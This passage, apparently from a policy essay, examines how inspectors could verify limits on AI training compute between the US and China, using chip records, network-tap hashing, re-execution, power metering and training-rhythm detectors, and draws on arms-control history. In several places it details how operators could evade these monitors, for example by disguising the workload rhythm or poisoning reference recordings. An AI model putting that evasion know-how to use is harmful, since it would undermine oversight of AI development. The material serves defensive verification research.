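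That would be useful for a rule about approved models. But a training limit requires a record of every hour, because a chip that ran an approved model at noon may have done something else at one o'clock. The software would also have to recognise a model or data set that the operator had disguised, which is still difficult.

The greater weakness is the security of the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its and AMD's technologies of this kind. Someone who extracted a chip's key could sign records of work that never happened, and inspectors would see nothing wrong with the signatures.

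Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. The installed stock is now several times larger. Chip records are therefore more promising for chips not yet designed than for the existing chips an agreement would have to cover first.

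### Reading the traffic

Inspectors could use separate devices to avoid having to trust the AI chips. For example, they could fit existing sites with network taps, which copy the data that pass along a cable. In a training run on 320 chips, the servers have to exchange updates to the model, so taps between servers would pick up traces of the run. Inspectors could then compare a random sample of the traffic with what the declared work should produce.

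Nobody yet has a complete method for making that comparison. The most informative connections, between chips in the same server, are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chips, so tapping them would require new hardware. Taps farther from the chips miss more of the traffic. Inspectors would also need the data unencrypted, or the keys to decrypt it.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, start with an easier place, the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. Their gateway device would work in five steps:

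1. The device intercepts every packet of data entering or leaving the site.
2. It overwrites fields in which the operator could hide a message, using random numbers that both sides helped to generate, and evens out the timing of packets, which could also carry a message.
3. It computes a hash of the contents.
4. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
5. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data for confidential checking.

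The operator cannot substitute different data afterwards, because the hashes would not match. If it submits real data that contradict its declaration, or fails to produce any, that would count against it. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site handles.

This gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving by cable, but it would not stop the run itself. The design depends on people and cameras to keep anyone from carrying the results out on a drive. The operator might also leave the model in the building and use it there. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, which is cheap by the standards of data centres, but they have published only a design and a feasibility study.

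MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a whole inspection system based on the same sequence of tapping, hashing and random challenges. It prioritises equipment that governments could fit quickly to existing data centres. It also adds repeating calculations on several kinds of trusted hardware, and wiping the chips' memory to leave fewer places where a secret model could be stored.

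### Running the declared work again

A record with a matching hash might still have been false from the start. Re-execution tests this by repeating part of the declared work. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for verifying limits on AI training that relies on re-execution, and most later proposals build on his. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. Inspectors choose some of those intervals, load the earlier copy, run the same code on the same data, and check whether the result matches the later copy.

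Suppose the operator declares a permitted training run of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and divides it into 1,000 intervals. Inspectors repeat 60 of them. If the operator invented 5% of the intervals, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is false. Repeating the 60 intervals would take 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about four days on 100 H100s.

The recalculated and recorded results will rarely match exactly, because computers round decimal numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay someone else to train a model. It uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the stored data, and requires the recalculated numbers to agree with the recorded ones to within a set tolerance. Checkers can test each block of the work separately and so divide the job among many machines.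 *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and sets its tolerance from the variation that honest runs produce.

A tolerance in the check leaves some room to cheat, and there may be other ways to pass. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might construct a plausible sequence of weights without doing the training, and they list better tests for such forgeries as an unsolved problem. The systems designed for paying customers also face a weaker opponent than a state with months to prepare.

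Inspectors cannot run these checks on the operator's machines, because those machines might return false results, and the operator will not send its code and weights abroad. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a small cluster that both sides secure. The verifying side supplies and operates the computers in an inner room, to guard against false results. The host controls the outer room, where it searches people as they leave, blocks radio signals, and limits what information goes out, to keep the code and weights from leaking.

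Re-execution makes it hard for a site to claim work it never did, but it cannot show that the site did nothing else. Inspectors therefore also need to know how much of the chips' time the declared work required.

### The compute balance

For the 100,000 H100s, 90 days contain 100,000 × 2,160 = 216 million chip-hours. An invented set of accounts might look like this:

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
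|---|---|
| Capacity | 216 |
| Inference for customers | −150 |
| Permitted training and research | −25 |
| Idle time, repairs and failed jobs | −36 |
| Unexplained | 5 |

The unexplained 5 million chip-hours are only 2.3% of the capacity, but they could deliver 7 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. That is seven times the amount at which the Scher draft bans training. A run of that threshold size would need about 0.7 million chip-hours.

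The accounts could also balance and still be false. Suppose the inference took place, but efficient software could have done it in 148 million chip-hours. The operator would then have 2 million to spare, enough for almost three banned runs. Re-execution helps because inspectors can time a job on their own cluster and ask why the operator needed longer. But they would have to know how efficiently a huge data centre can run, and Baker and colleagues list estimating this as another open problem.

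Sensors can check fairly well whether a chip is idle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an idle Nvidia A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, far less than one under heavy load. They also found that a power reading can rule out very little hidden computation when the chip is busy.

But operations do not all use the same amount of energy. On the A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on how precise the numbers were. Even when inspectors know that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, it may have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. An operator whose declared work uses only 1.10 picojoules per operation can use the difference for hidden work on 8-bit numbers, at 0.51 picojoules each. This allows about (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14 hidden operations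 for every declared one. Uncertainty about idle power leaves room for hidden work equal to a further 26% of the chip's capacity.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, though 8-bit operations run twice as fast. If declared work uses a share h of the capacity, the most that could be hidden, again as a share of capacity, is the smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h).

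Both equal about 1.16 when h is 0.42. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in 16-bit numbers. That calculation assumes every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible in practice, but a schedule the researchers constructed still hid 41%.

Re-execution and other restrictions narrow the range of energy that honest work could have used. Under the strictest set, the limit falls to 5.9%. If H100s behave like the A100, that would be about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days at the example site, 46 times the threshold of the draft's ban. A power balance of this quality could exclude a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, but it could exclude one of 10^24 FLOP only at a site with no more than about 2,200 chips.

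### Recognising training by its rhythm

Inspectors can look for signs of training in the pattern of a site's power use as well as in its total energy use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method that sonar operators use to follow a wandering tone. In simulations, the adapted method recognised at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needs only two power readings a second.

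They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, hiding up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. That would deter some violators, but a government that badly wanted the model might accept the extra compute.

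The test was a simulation, and the cheat was large, with the main training run using 90% of the peak computing power. The simulation treated four other training runs, at 1.25% each, as ordinary background. A run of 10^24 FLOP spread over 90 days would use a third of 1% of the example site's capacity, so a meter on the site's main cable would probably miss it.

Sensors on individual chips can do much better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that earlier classifiers separated training from other work with 97% to 98% accuracy, but that some unfamiliar disguises cut detection to between 43% and 88%. Those classifiers had learned from examples of training. Kimpson instead recorded the electric current of one Nvidia H200 while it was idle or doing permitted work, and trained a program to raise an alarm at anything different.

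The program detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden between stretches of inference, some of them only five seconds long. The median delay was three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The result is impressive, but it comes from one chip running a small model of 168 million weights, and nobody had adapted the disguises to evade this detector.

The detector also depends on honest reference recordings. If inspectors forget to record a permitted kind of work, the detector usually raises alarms when that work runs, which reveals the mistake. An operator can do more damage by slipping some training into the recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from a set of 340 five-second samples of declared work. Adding 18 samples of training, 90 seconds in all, reduced the detection of one kind of disguised training to zero. The detector still recognised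 ordinary training, so testing it on that would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors should therefore control the operator's chips during recording, or record on their own chips if the results carry over to the operator's.

Even if nobody cheated, one false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, and software could ignore alarms that affect only one chip at a time. But inspectors would still need to know which faults and unusual workloads commonly set off the detector. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another presentation of MIRI's system, recommends tests to find this out before deployment, and an agreed sequence of further disclosures when an alarm persists.

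### Giving inspectors an answer without the data

Each of these methods works better with more data, but a host has good reason to hand over less. Proposals for minimal disclosure try to resolve this by having machines examine all the data and give inspectors only the conclusion. Amodo, the company that hosted the chip in Kimpson's test, suggests in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the parties first agree on a short list of claims to check. Weights, customers' data and details of unrelated infrastructure would stay private.

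A pass or fail for each of 3,200 random checks takes up 400 bytes, while a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. A host that can see and limit what leaves the jointly secured cluster can therefore be confident that no one is stealing its model through the test results. Smaller secrets are harder to protect, because 400 bytes could include the size of a military project if the inspectors were free to choose questions that revealed it.

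*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a separate security chip, called a guarantee processor, to each AI chip. The guarantee processor would issue receipts showing which data were processed and what was done with them. Other devices would combine thousands of receipts into a single statement, such as the total compute used in a training run, and discard the details. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such processors could also track FLOP without counting the same work twice, and would erase their secrets if someone broke into the casing. In the future, an AI agent might examine the receipts for the inspectors and report only its conclusion, but both sides would have to trust the agent.

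Cryptography offers a way to check a computation without trusting any device. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. Producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the resources needed for inference, light adjustments to an existing model, and small-scale training, and found that memory limits what is feasible. It lists seven problems to solve before such proofs become practical. Even if they become practical, the proofs would not settle the main question of whether other computations also took place.

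Minimal disclosure makes errors harder to find. An inspector who receives only a "pass" has to rely on whoever wrote the test, and loses the chance to read the log and notice something strange that no one thought to ask about.

### Who builds the devices

The United States would not trust a sensor that China had designed and built alone, because it might fail to report violations. China would not want an American sensor in its data centres, because it might also be a listening device or a means of sabotage. Who should design and build the sensor depends on how complicated it is.

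For simple devices, the two sides could agree on one open design, watch the units being made, and take some of them apart. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 power sensors and the suspicious side dismantles 100 at random. If 20 of the 1,000 contain a hidden transmitter, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. Kimpson's sensor, a coil around a power cable, was about as easy to examine as a measuring device can be.

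Dismantling is much less reliable for processors. A malicious factory can alter a chip by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors without visibly changing the layout. A survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single method of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Sampling chips at random doesn't help if examiners can't recognise a tampered one.

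Their gateway therefore contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Each side relies on its own components and can check what the other's components send. A passive splitter, a piece of glass without electronics, gives the host a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. The host can calculate the same hashes and confirm that nothing else left the building. Both sides contribute to each random number, so neither can choose it. MIRI's plan applies a related idea to the analysis by having separately supplied computers repeat the same check. If they disagree, at least one is faulty or compromised.

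The extra cost of duplicate equipment seems bearable next to $3 billion of chips. The number of devices needed may be a greater obstacle. Baker and colleagues think precise measurement might take one sensor or tap per AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Installing one per rack would be much quicker but would leave larger measurement errors.

### How soon a site could be verifiable

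The most optimistic assessment, from the University of Oxford, is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing immediately, but probably could after a few years of serious effort (its summary table allows five). They would need to install specialised verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could analyse confidential records. The paper deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including rapid progress in training methods, training spread over many sites, and military use of the same chips.

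Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they list problems that would have to be solved in those few years. Engineers would need a way to tell from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, tests that detect invented training records, reliable estimates of how efficiently a site can run, and tamper-proof cases for the servers. The two assessments are compatible, since in both, success depends on work that had barely begun. They are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage is an author of both.

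The 2026 experiments made progress on parts of that list. Detecting training on a single chip now looks feasible, and the limits of power accounting are much clearer. But no one has publicly tested a complete system on a working data centre, with one team trying to hide a run and another trying to find it. Five years is a reasonable target for ruling out runs that take up a large part of a site. That target looks optimistic for the Scher draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because the measurement would have to be accurate to a fraction of one percent.

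Researchers from China have joined this work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (24 November 2026) describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These correspond roughly to the stages of the inspection described here, with people checking a site, calculations supporting a claim, and equipment built into the data centre. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and call for research on them that both countries can trust. A practical first project would be a pair of small test clusters, one in each country, where engineers from both sides could attack the sensors before either government had to rely on them.

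## Judging compliance when the evidence is disputed

Suppose the sensors at a declared data centre show that its chips did more work than the operator can account for. Engineers would check the instruments, and the inspectorate would ask the operator for an explanation and compare it with other records. The inspectorate might then report a 46% chance of a banned training run, as in the earlier example of an alarm. Governments would have to decide from that figure whether to judge that the limit had been broken.

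To do that, they would have to weigh two possible mistakes. If M is the harm from ignoring a real violation and F is the harm from accusing a country that has complied, an accusation does less harm on average than silence once the probability of a violation exceeds

F ÷ (F + M).

A government that thinks a missed violation is three times as bad as a false accusation should accuse when the probability of a violation is above 25%. If it thinks the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two governments could therefore accept the inspectors' estimate of 46% and still disagree about whether to accuse.

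A false accusation can easily do as much harm as a missed violation. If the accuser leaves the agreement and starts training again, the accused country will probably follow, and both will be back in the race they wanted to end. A monitoring system with a 1% chance each month of wrongly implicating a country has a 70% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. To keep the ten-year risk below 10%, the monthly chance would have to be under 0.09%, or about 1% a year. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would lower the risk, but it would also mean missing more violations unless the instruments improve.

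### How much verification is adequate

American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable", or said that it was not, without stating F and M. Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, argues that such a judgement can't be purely technical. Her doctoral thesis, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990), treats evaluating another state's cooperation as a political problem in its own right.

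Instruments have detection limits, evasion takes resources, and engineers can measure how often false alarms occur. These facts rule out some standards for judging compliance, but several usually remain, and governments choose among them according to how much they want the agreement. Gallagher (2002), in *Verification and advanced co-operative security*, points out that the same position on verification can come from opposite motives. A state may insist on strict verification because it wants to be confident of compliance or because it wants the talks to fail. It may accept weak verification because it badly wants a treaty, has secrets to protect, or has no real interest in limits.

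The test-ban talks support her view. By the end of the 1960s, seismologists had the monitoring capability that Washington had wanted in 1963, but no complete ban followed. The Reagan administration later said that a complete ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. But a government that does not want a treaty will reject any verification standard, so these cases mainly show that governments sometimes used verification as an excuse.

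American officials changed their standard for verifying arms control while the technology, including satellites, stayed much the same. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book by Allan Krass for the Stockholm peace research institute, says the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations wanted "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States would detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which was also supposed to make ambiguous situations less likely.

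Krass divides American attitudes to treaty violations into three schools. The first cared only about violations that could affect the military balance. The second regarded every violation as serious, because tolerating small ones would invite large ones. The third presumed that the Soviet Union was cheating, and its members liked to cite a "theorem": "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. When a senator asked Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, whether his wife would be content to hear that he was "adequately faithful", Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. His answer fits arms control, because the alternative to an imperfectly verified treaty is usually no treaty.

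Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, defended SALT II by arguing that the Soviet Union faced a "double bind", because it could hide only violations too small to matter and the United States would detect larger ones in time to respond. This argument was persuasive when each side had thousands of warheads. It works less well for AI, because better training methods keep reducing how large a training run must be to matter, and smaller runs are easier to hide.

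### A standard written in advance

Governments could try to settle the argument before anyone is under suspicion by agreeing on three numbers: the size of violation that inspectors must be able to detect, the probability of detecting it, and the deadline for doing so. The IAEA has worked this way for decades. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, within about a month if the plutonium is already separated from used fuel. Critics say a competent designer needs less, but the agency can use the figure to plan its inspections, and outsiders can use it to judge the agency's performance.

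Even a sensible limit on how much cheating may go undetected can be hard to defend in public. Krass discusses a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives. Its supporters would have accepted monitoring that could miss secret production equal to 1% of the American stockpile each year. That amount would hardly have changed the balance of power, but it was enough for about 1,000 weapons. Brown predicted that a president who called such monitoring adequate would end up on the front page of the New York Times.

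Krass also asks how high the probability of detection should be. A worried government might want 90%, though 30% might be enough to deter cheating. Gan's model of an AI pause gives 32%, close to the lower figure.

A standard for AI training could read as follows:

*Monitoring must have at least a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared training run of 10^25 FLOP before the run is half complete. The chance of a false finding against a party that complies must be below 1% a year. Computation at several sites counts as one run if the sites train the same model. The parties will review the figure of 10^25 every year.*

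The size is ten times the Scher draft's limit, since a smaller secret run would probably change little. The deadline is a share of the run, not a number of days, because the speed of a run depends on how many chips it uses:

| H100s in the secret run | Time until the run is half complete | Time left to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 145 days | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 14 days | 14 days |
| 100,000 | 35 hours | 35 hours |

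Existing methods could not meet this standard everywhere. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 90 days of power readings could still miss more than four hidden runs of this size.

Every number in a written standard also reflects a political choice. Daley lists questions that negotiators would fight over, such as how to count a training run spread over several sites and when better training methods make the threshold obsolete. He expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments" presented as engineering requirements. A written standard would not stop a later government from reinterpreting it, as the Reagan administration did with SALT, but it would make the change visible. An opponent who wanted 99% instead of 90% would have to explain what had changed since the signing. Gallagher is right that the facts do not determine the standard, but governments can set it once,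 in public, instead of reopening the choice in every dispute.

### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981, Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia for use against rebels. If he was right, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) describes the evidence. The CIA had recruited the Hmong, a people in the highlands of Laos, to fight the communists. Hmong refugees said that aircraft had sprayed their villages with an oily yellow liquid, and that people who touched it vomited, bled and died. By the end of 1981 there were reports of 260 attacks in Laos and at least 6,500 deaths. Some refugees handed over leaves with sticky yellow spots.

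The symptoms matched no known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, an American military toxicologist, noticed that they resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins from moulds that grow on grain. A laboratory then reported finding these toxins in a sample, and Haig made the charge public about two months after Watson noticed the resemblance.

In January 1982 a British government scientist found under a microscope that one of the yellow rain samples was mostly pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples, and all of them consisted mainly of pollen. American officials first mentioned the pollen publicly in November 1982, when they said it was part of the weapon and helped to keep the poison in the victims' lungs. Their response was a clear example of a tendency SIPRI warns about, in which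 states, like individuals, use evidence to reinforce what they already believe.

Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf, which would be very odd for something made in a Soviet factory. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild bees in Thailand, recognised the spots from their description as bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert saw a swarm near Chiang Mai cover an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots in a few minutes. The bees flew too high for people on the ground to see them easily. An American government team saw similar showers the next month. Refugees who said they had witnessed attacks looked at leaves with bee droppings on them and identified the droppings as the poison.

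The American government has never formally withdrawn the yellow rain charge. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the charge appeared in the president's first report to Congress on Soviet violations, in 1984, and was still in the 1987 edition. Tucker called the affair a "persisting mystery" in 2001, and some writers on Hmong history want a new investigation.

Meselson led the criticism, so he is not a neutral historian of it. But government scientists in six countries, including the United States, found that the samples were indistinguishable from bee droppings. That explains the yellow spots very well, though it does not rule out the use of some chemical in Laos, where many Hmong died in the war. Still, the refugees' accounts alone are no longer enough to support the charge of toxin warfare, because witnesses had mistaken a natural event for an attack, and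 no physical evidence for the charge has survived scrutiny.

According to EBSCO's *Yellow Rain Hearing*, the United States had lost credibility among scientists abroad by the late 1980s. The false toxin charge probably also helped a real violator, by making the American case about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss. Meselson, who was right about the bees, was wrong about Sverdlovsk, where the American government correctly blamed an anthrax leak. A council that relied on the reputation of either Meselson or the government to judge both cases would have got one of them wrong.

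### Who could block a finding

Haig made the yellow rain charge without needing approval from any independent body. Other disputes went to standing bodies, whose rules on who could block a finding differed widely.

| Body | How it decides | Who can block a finding |
|---|---|---|
| SALT Standing Consultative Commission, from 1972 | Agreement between the American and Soviet delegations | Either government |
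| INF Special Verification Commission, from 1988 | Agreement between the parties | The accused party |
| OPCW attribution team, from 2018 | Investigators reach their own conclusions | No member state |
| IAEA Board of Governors | Majority vote of 35 governments | No single government, but a majority can refuse or delay |

The SALT commission met in private, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. This privacy helped the two sides resolve misunderstandings. When the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos were blocking its satellites' view, the United States made the shelters smaller, and neither government had to admit a violation. Baker and colleagues cite a study that calls such continuing consultation perhaps the most important form of cooperation in arms control. But the commission could do nothing about the radar at Krasnoyarsk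 while the Soviet Union denied the breach. The INF commission had the same weakness. According to CSIS, the United States called a meeting about the 9M729 missile in November 2016, and the talks soon stalled.

The IAEA's board can find a country in breach over that country's objections. It did so with North Korea in 1993 by 28 votes to 2, with China one of the two opponents. In 2003 the agency's director general reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear work, but the board made no formal finding of non-compliance until September 2005, because European governments were negotiating with Tehran. The delay supports Gallagher's view, since the governments already knew the main facts and were deciding when it would be useful to call them a breach. After finding a breach, the board can only refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto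 sanctions.

The OPCW's team replaced an earlier group of investigators that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. In 2017 Russia vetoed the Security Council's renewal of that group's mandate. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then gave the OPCW the task of identifying culprits, in a vote that no country could veto. Its investigators can name a culprit without any government's approval. Members still vote on penalties, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15.

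An AI agreement could copy this division by letting inspectors publish what they measured while governments keep control of the penalties. This would improve on the Scher draft, under which the United States or China could block challenge inspections. But neither country has accepted such an arrangement for itself. None of the four bodies has formally found the United States, Russia or China in breach of an agreement, and China voted against creating the OPCW's team.

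### What the remedies cost

Preserving evidence is the cheapest protection against a dispute that begins late. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data inspectors need to check a model's past answers would add about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, or $100,000 on a bill of $1 billion. The greater concern is a leak, because the data may include medical records or state secrets. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days where nothing looks wrong. That would protect customers, but a whistleblower might come forward a year later, after the data had been deleted. Inspectors could instead use hashes of the data to choose a small sample for the operator to keep for several years.

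Several laboratories should then analyse disputed evidence without knowing where it came from. The Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain* concludes from the affair that laboratory results need independent confirmation and that any hypothesis needs wide criticism. The OPCW already sends its samples to more than one laboratory and includes harmless control samples. Similar controls from ordinary Thai forests would probably have exposed the mistake about the yellow spots within weeks. For AI, each team could receive unlabelled power readings from the suspect site and from known training and inference runs.

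Suppose each of three teams recognises 80% of training runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest workloads. If their errors are independent and at least two teams must agree before a workload is flagged, together they will recognise 90% of training runs and wrongly flag only 0.7% of honest workloads. However, using three teams delays the judgment by days or weeks and lets more people see sensitive data. The improvement also disappears if all three teams use the same contaminated reference recordings.

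Secret evidence is harder to test in this way. CSIS wants the American government to release intelligence faster, and argues that much of it would not reveal how agencies obtained it. Before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States published intelligence about Russia's plans, which soon proved correct. By contrast, it took more than four years to explain its 9M729 charge publicly. But publishing an intercept may reveal to the other side which line to stop using, and publishing an agent's report may identify the agent. A country that exposes a source to prove one violation may miss the next. Published evidence can also still be false, as Curveball's story was when Powell presented it in his speech about Iraq. Agencies could protect their sources better by using them to decide where to look, then publishing something less sensitive, such as a commercial satellite picture of the same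 site.

Open-source investigators have no secret sources to protect, and after the attack on Douma they published their conclusions months before the OPCW did. CSIS recommends government funding and training for them. The funding would pay for more work, but it would also make it easier for an accused state to call them agents of the accuser. Grants from a foundation or from several neutral governments would be safer. These investigators could help settle whether a data centre exists, but they could contribute little to a dispute over what its chips computed.

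An inspectorate could also prepare the public before any dispute by publishing how its tests, such as power metering, work, how often they fail, and what innocent causes have set them off. People would then already know something about the tests when the inspectorate made its first statement in a crisis. Publishing this would also tell cheats something about the tests' limits, so the inspectorate would have to leave out details of how to exploit them.

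Governments will also need time to check a story before they react to it. *Beyond Accusation* (Dong, 2026) proposes that the United States and China agree to consult each other for a few hours before they respond politically to an incident involving AI-generated content. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compares this with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after a critical message in the Cuban Missile Crisis had taken almost twelve hours to arrive and be decoded. Forensic experts may need days or weeks to examine a fake video, so a few hours would seldom be enough to establish the truth, but it might be enough for one government to tell the other that a document was not its own.

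CSIS suggests that a treaty could require parties to raise concerns about disinformation through official channels, and could count claims made elsewhere as violations. This would be a bad rule for an AI agreement, because a party that was cheating could use the official channels to delay, then accuse the honest party of a violation for speaking publicly.

Joint tests before a crisis would give both sides the same error rates to argue from. The Group of Scientific Experts ran such tests for seismology over two decades. Daley wants a faster version for AI, and proposes agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave, disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A trusted panel would handle the parts that could teach evasion. After that, a government that demanded more access would have to point to a test result. The work would also train people. VCDNP's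 *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from a research centre in Vienna, warns that future negotiators may lose the necessary skills while arms control is stalled.

Joint tests seem the most worthwhile of these remedies, because the others depend on knowing how reliable the evidence is. A drawback is that each government would learn how well the other can monitor it.

### Acting before the model is finished

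Governments had time for slow judgements about missiles and radars. The Soviet Union admitted the breach at Krasnoyarsk six years after its discovery, and it could still dismantle the radar. But a 10-gigabit network connection can copy a finished AI model with 100 billion weights in under three minutes. The violator could then delete the original in front of inspectors, and nobody could prove that no other copy existed. Daley writes that a regime provides information but no warning if it detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

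Reporting, analysis, explanation and decision therefore all have to be completed before the training run ends. Under the standard proposed above, a run on 10,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the operator reports every week, and the inspectors need two days for analysis, the operator three days to reply and the council five days to decide, the process takes up to 17 days. With monthly reports it could take 40 days, by which time the model would be finished. Baker and colleagues note that checking twice as often costs about twice as much, and that saving a few hours is worth little if the politicians need days.

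At 100,000 H100s, the whole run would take three days. No council could hear an explanation and vote in that time. Someone would have to act while the finding was still ambiguous, which is tolerable only if the action does limited harm to an innocent country. Baker and colleagues suggest a range of responses, from mild to severe:

| Response | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The operator explains the anomaly and supplies records | Time that a cheat could use |
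| Focused investigation | Inspectors take more samples and interview more staff at the suspect site | Fewer inspectors for other sites |
| More intrusive checks | Tests reveal more detail, and people may eventually read the code | Exposed secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The operator turns off some or all of its chips during the investigation | Lost computing and interrupted services |
| Partial penalty | The other parties impose part of the agreed punishment | Possible punishment of an innocent country |

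The formula at the start of this section sets a separate probability threshold for each response. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, pausing 100,000 H100s would cost about $5 million a day. If missing a prohibited training run would do 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, a pause is justified once the probability of a violation exceeds about 5%. A formal accusation that might end the agreement needs far better evidence. Inspectors who put the probability of a violation at 46% could therefore recommend a pause without anyone having to accuse the country of cheating.

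A pause would not stop a run at an undeclared site, and a rival could abuse it by raising one suspicion after another. The agreement could limit how many pause days each party can demand a year and make that party pay compensation if its suspicion proved wrong. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, which protects against abuse but takes time. At the largest sites, governments would have to agree beforehand which readings automatically trigger a short pause. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept automatic pauses until tests have shown how often they would be triggered by mistake.

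Partial penalties are for a country that causes many ambiguous incidents, none of them serious enough to punish alone. Daley suggests suspending some of that country's access to the other party's market. If ten unrelated incidents each have a 30% chance of being a violation, the chance that all ten are innocent is under 3%. But if one faulty meter caused all ten, they are no more incriminating than a single incident, so inspectors should replace the meter before anyone imposes a penalty.
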